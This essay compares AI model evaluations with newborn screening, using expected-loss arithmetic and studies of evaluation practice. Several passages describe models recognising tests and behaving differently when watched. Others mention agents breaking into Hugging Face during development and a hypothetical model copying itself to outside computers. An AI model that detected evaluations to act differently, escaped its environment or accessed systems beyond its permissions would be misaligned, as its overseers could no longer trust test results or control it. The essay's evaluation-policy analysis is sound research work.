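An expected loss is the probability-weighted average of the losses across all possible outcomes, including the cost of the action. The formula assumes that people choose the best action given what they know. The cost of the test is then subtracted from the value.

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing a harm that would cost 100, and a safeguard costs 10. A free test shows without error whether this model is one of the harmful ones. The expected losses depend on how much of the harm the safeguard prevents:

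| Policy | Safeguard prevents 80% | Safeguard prevents 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the safeguard | 5 | 5 |
| Always use it | 11 | 14.75 |
| Use it only after a positive result | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| Value of the test | 3.5 | 0 |

Without the test, the best policy in both columns is to do nothing and accept an expected loss of 5. If the safeguard prevents 80% of the harm, a developer who gets a positive result spends 10 to save 80. That happens 5% of the time, so the test is worth 5% of 70, or 3.5. If the safeguard prevents only 5% of the harm, the developer would spend 10 to save 5 even when the danger is certain, so no result justifies using it and even a perfect test is worth nothing.

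Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a general version of this for companies that evaluate AI agents. An evaluation has no value, however large or frequent, if the company cannot adjust its repairs to the findings or has fixed its plans in advance. It also has no value when the safeguard is free, because the company should then use the safeguard on every model without waiting for a result.

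False positives reduce the test's value. If the test also flags 10% of harmless models, the developer wastes 10 on 9.5% of all models, and the value falls from 3.5 to 2.55. It reaches zero at a false positive rate of about 37%. That limit is much lower for a rare harm. With the same costs and a harm as rare as PKU, at 1 in 15,000, the test would become worthless at a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,100. In the first example, a confirming test that costs 1 and clears every false alarm would bring the value back up to about 3.4.

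Even a free test can do harm, because people find a positive result hard to ignore, though in theory they could. The doctors who put children with histidinemia on a diet found it hard. If the developer feels obliged to use the safeguard that prevents only 5% of the harm whenever a model tests positive, and 10% of harmless models test positive, the developer's expected loss rises from 5 without the test to 6.2 with it.

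A test whose results nobody can usefully act on today may still help someone develop a response. Suppose running it raises the chance of finding the 80% safeguard in time for the next ten models by 10 percentage points. Each of those models would gain 3.5 from the safeguard, so the test is worth 10% of 35, which is 3.5 again. The test doesn't have this extra value if researchers would have found the safeguard anyway or could not learn anything from the results.

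Zhang and Esposito studied micro1, a recruitment firm that uses an AI agent called Zara to interview job candidates. Responses to evaluations were probably scarcer there than the evaluations themselves. Between March and August 2026, reviewers graded 2,611 interviews in roughly fortnightly batches. In those five months the firm changed the agent's behaviour in live interviews three times, and its records don't link any of the changes to an evaluation finding. This doesn't prove that engineers were the bottleneck, because the record would look the same if the firm had chosen to save up changes for a few big releases. Interview complaints fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, but the firm had no unevaluated agent for comparison, so it's impossible to tell whether the evaluations caused the fall.

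### Where the two fields are alike

The two fields are most alike in the price of one more result. Burlina, Polo and colleagues (2015), in *Neonatal Expanded Screening toward lysosomal storage disorders*, argued that adding even a disorder with no accepted treatment to an MS/MS panel might be cost-effective, because it could spare a sick child a long series of diagnostic tests and help the parents decide about further children. Those are real responses to a result, but the low price covers only the laboratory run.

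The comparison holds almost completely for the way added tests make results harder to interpret. An extra score from an AI judge is just as cheap, but *From More to Better* (2026) points out that each new evaluation makes the results as a whole harder to interpret. If a developer looks at 40 independent scores, each with a 5% chance of a worrying value by luck alone, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

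In both fields, the available instrument also influences what people look for. The National Academies describe a "technological imperative", the belief that people must use a technology once it exists, and contrast it with the precautionary principle of waiting until the risks are understood. The American panel came to include conditions that nobody had asked to find, because MS/MS could detect them. In AI, the limits of measurement more often lead to dangers being left out. Researchers can generate a test for almost any behaviour they can describe, but OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers it can measure.

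Newborn screening is about to face the same choice on a larger scale. A laboratory could sequence a baby's whole genome and analyse only the genes on a fixed list. Members of an ethics board for an earlier federal research programme strongly opposed using sequencing to report anything beyond serious, urgent and treatable conditions. A developer has less reason to ignore parts of a transcript, since a problem it misses could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

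Researchers in both fields know too little about natural history, and the gap is wider in AI. Screening programmes have found 3-MCC deficiency in between 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 68,000 babies, according to Gragnaniello and colleagues, and doctors still cannot predict which of those babies will fall ill. *A framework for evaluating long-term impact of newborn screening*, which draws on the Dutch programme, says that officials usually cannot tell whether the benefits exceed the harms until some time after screening starts, and therefore recommends evaluating each condition periodically. For AI models, no one has shown how often a high score for sabotage in a test leads to sabotage in use. Findings about a model also go out of date, because its developer may replace it within months, whereas a metabolic disease will be the same in twenty years. AI developers therefore cannot wait for two decades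 of follow-up.

Advocates and manufacturers have helped to lengthen newborn panels. According to *Population-Based Screening of Newborns*, 23 states with 54% of American births in 2021 between them required tests for 20 conditions that were not on the federal list. State programmes gave legislation, advice from their own committees and advocacy as reasons. AI also has campaigners for more testing, but its developers have different incentives from the makers of screening kits. A company that makes a Duchenne kit sells more kits when a state adds Duchenne to its panel, whereas an AI developer that adds a capability threshold may have to delay its own product. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to run many tests but make few of them binding.

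Newborn screening panels seldom shrink, but conditions are sometimes removed. *Current Status of Newborn Bloodspot Screening Worldwide 2024* reports that after a review in 2015, New Zealand stopped screening for 3-MCC deficiency and five related conditions because experts saw no clinical benefit to the child. Two years later it dropped carnitine uptake defect over doubts about the test and the treatment. The National Academies also want an American committee to consider removing conditions regularly.

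AI developers' commitments change much more easily. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from a threshold for speeding up AI research, in a revision it said had sharpened its capability levels. For 64% of material changes, readers could not tell from the developer's own summary which commitment had changed and in what direction, and weakenings were harder to spot than improvements.

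Those figures are approximate, because AI models did much of the coding and no other person checked it independently. Zhu also counted 173 new commitments, so developers added or strengthened about as many as they loosened or dropped, and the figures don't show that the frameworks are getting shorter. But the comparison mostly fails on this point, because a developer can weaken a promise on its own authority, in a document that few people compare with the previous version.

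### Where they differ

American programmes screen about 3.6 million babies a year and identify more than 7,000 who need treatment, or roughly 1 in 500, according to the National Academies. A large AI developer has only a few new models to judge, so it can spend weeks on each positive result, as OpenAI did with Astra, and false positives do not accumulate in the same way. But it also has too few cases to learn from, and there will never be enough frontier models for a comparison like the Australian one, which covered two million babies.

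Alerts about users are a different matter, because the arithmetic of newborn screening applies to them almost unchanged.

The same division appears in the harm that a label can do. A false positive in newborn screening can distress parents. When the false positive is about a model, the developer loses time and money, and its customers may lose a useful tool. Overdiagnosis is still possible, since a company may restrict a model that would never have hurt anyone. A mistaken alert about a user, however, can send the police to an innocent person's home, which is worse than most false positives in newborn screening.

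The greatest advantage AI developers have over doctors is that they can repeat their tests. They can run one scenario a thousand times, change a single detail, and compare copies of the same model with and without a safeguard. A randomised trial of MCAD screening would have needed millions of babies. The rarity of a problem is therefore a much weaker excuse for missing evidence in AI, at least about how a model behaves in tests.

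Repeated scores can be compared only if the reviewers apply similar standards. At micro1, two reviewers who graded the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's real improvement of 0.53 over the whole period. The raw scores flattened when the stricter reviewer joined, and the improvement showed only after Zhang and Esposito corrected for the difference between reviewers.

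AI models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. For a random pair with one of each, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each commercial developer did better than that developer's older ones. Because the models were asked, these results don't show that they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

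The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, but it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator was right to decline if it thought that a dangerous model and a safe one would both have passed, since the result could not then have informed any decision. Recognition usually undermines good results more than bad ones, but a bad result can also mislead, because a model may misbehave precisely when it thinks nothing in the simulation is real.

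A test can have value even when no other safeguard exists, because the developer can keep the model off the market. In the earlier example, if withholding a harmful model costs the developer 60 and prevents all 100 of the harm, a perfect test is worth 5% of 40, or 2. But if a rival soon releases a similar model and half the harm happens anyway, withholding costs 60 to save 50, and the test is worth nothing. The same is true if the developer would release the model whatever the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says evaluation can fail when other priorities override accurate results. Withholding a model also can't prevent harm during development, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

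Finally, the danger from AI grows between tests. PKU is no more harmful this year than in 1961, so a programme that takes three years to add a test loses three years of benefit but still faces the same disease. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a danger that changes over time. In that model, weak testing biases estimates of the danger and delays the discovery that a system has crossed a threshold.

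Even a single product can change unexpectedly. Much of the change in Zara's scores happened between the firm's recorded updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could not have told whether the agent had changed as much as it did around its largest update. The estimate is very rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, but it gives a reason for frequent cheap tests that has no counterpart in newborn screening.

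### Testing before there is a remedy

The best reason to test for a danger that nobody yet knows how to control is that the results can give developers time to prepare. For example, a developer might consider a model dangerous if it can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and release three models, six months apart, that complete 10%, 20% and 40%. None of the three needs a safeguard, but the score doubles each time, which suggests that the next model will need one and that the developer has about six months to build it. If the developer had waited for a proven safeguard before running any tests, it would have learned of the danger only when the fourth model arrived. The trend may not continue, but even a rough forecast is useful when a safeguard takes longer to build than a model.

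Test results can also help researchers develop remedies for problems that have none yet. The officials who wanted to screen American babies for untreatable diseases made this argument, but it is stronger for AI. *Insights into National Laboratory Newborn Screening and Future Prospects* notes that geneticists hope to develop treatments by adding such conditions to screening panels, but says most of the treatments will probably take many years. By then the babies who supplied the data will usually be too old to benefit. An AI developer that finds a fix after testing a model can apply it to its next model, and sometimes to the one people are already using.

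Publishing results lets other people respond as well. Even if a company has no safeguard against a model's hacking ability, software firms can hurry to fix their own products, customers can wait, and legislators can set rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "if-then commitments" for promises, such as Anthropic's, to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only if someone runs the test and reports the result.

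The first argument against adding tests is that they can give false reassurance. Suppose a precaution costs only 3 and prevents 80% of the harm in the earlier example. The developer should use it on every model, for an expected loss of 4. Now suppose the developer gets a free test that never raises a false alarm but catches only one harmful model in five, perhaps because the others detect that they are being tested. If the developer trusts the test and drops the precaution for every model that passes, its expected loss rises to 4.23.

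Tests also take people away from other work. The people who read the results, investigate the odd ones and explain them to decision-makers are often the same people who could be building safeguards. Zhang and Esposito conclude that a company cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends identifying which decisions depend on an evaluation before anyone builds it, which would stop many tests at the planning stage. *From More to Better* is more permissive, giving the example of a test for one debugging task, which can help engineers improve a coding agent without ever determining whether it launches. This exception is reasonable because the engineers themselves act on the results.

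Staff also take alarms less seriously each time one sounds and nothing follows, whether the alarm was false or was true but left them no action to take. They learn that a red mark on a chart changes nothing, so a result that deserves an urgent response will look to them like all the others. A developer that publishes 40 scores and acts on none of them may also gain an undeserved reputation for openness.

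These objections are strong against large collections of scores that nobody in particular has to read. They are weaker against a few well-made tests for severe dangers, where six months' notice could be worth far more than the staff time the tests take. They are strongest against alerts about individuals, because innocent people are harmed now while the research benefits may come later.

### A separate research tier

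Both fields have looked for a compromise by separating tests that lead to action from tests that are still under study. The optional tests in Massachusetts were an early example, and newer studies do the same with DNA. According to the National Academies, the Early Check study in North Carolina offers parents one panel of 178 treatable childhood conditions and another of 29 less treatable ones. The GUARDIAN study has one panel of 327 conditions for which early treatment prevents or reduces symptoms, and another of 142 disorders in which medicine can control epilepsy but only partly treats the rest of the disease.

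The National Academies insist on keeping such research apart from routine screening, and Moyer and colleagues had also objected to using compulsory tests to recruit research subjects. Parents choose whether to join the research studies. Many families turned down earlier sequencing studies because they worried about privacy or discrimination by insurers. Their refusals slow research, but they also show that universal testing would have included many families who did not want it.

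OpenAI's Research Categories have no deadline and no outside judge, so the company can leave an inconvenient danger under study indefinitely. The British pilot of five extra MS/MS conditions had both, which made it useful. According to *The Cost-Effectiveness of Expanding the UK Newborn Bloodspot Screening Programme*, the pilot ran for a year and was meant to inform the decision whether to include the conditions. The National Screening Committee, which advises the government on the basis of independent assessments, could then recommend some conditions and reject others.

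A research tier for AI would also need a rule for emergencies. If an exploratory test finds a model copying itself to outside computers, the developer cannot set the result aside just because the category has no threshold yet. The developer could agree in advance to stop work after certain findings until someone outside the research team has reviewed them. Consent is simpler for tests on models because they involve no members of the public, but it matters a great deal when experimental software searches private conversations. Slingshot AI asked Ash's users for consent before studying their conversations.

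Separate tiers do not always produce evidence that a response works, because pilots often have no comparison group. BabySeq, another American study, has one because it chooses at random which babies to sequence. AI companies could often randomize too, at little cost. For example, before giving every parent an experimental alert about a teenager's distress, a company could offer it to a random half of the families who volunteer and compare how the teenagers in both halves are doing.
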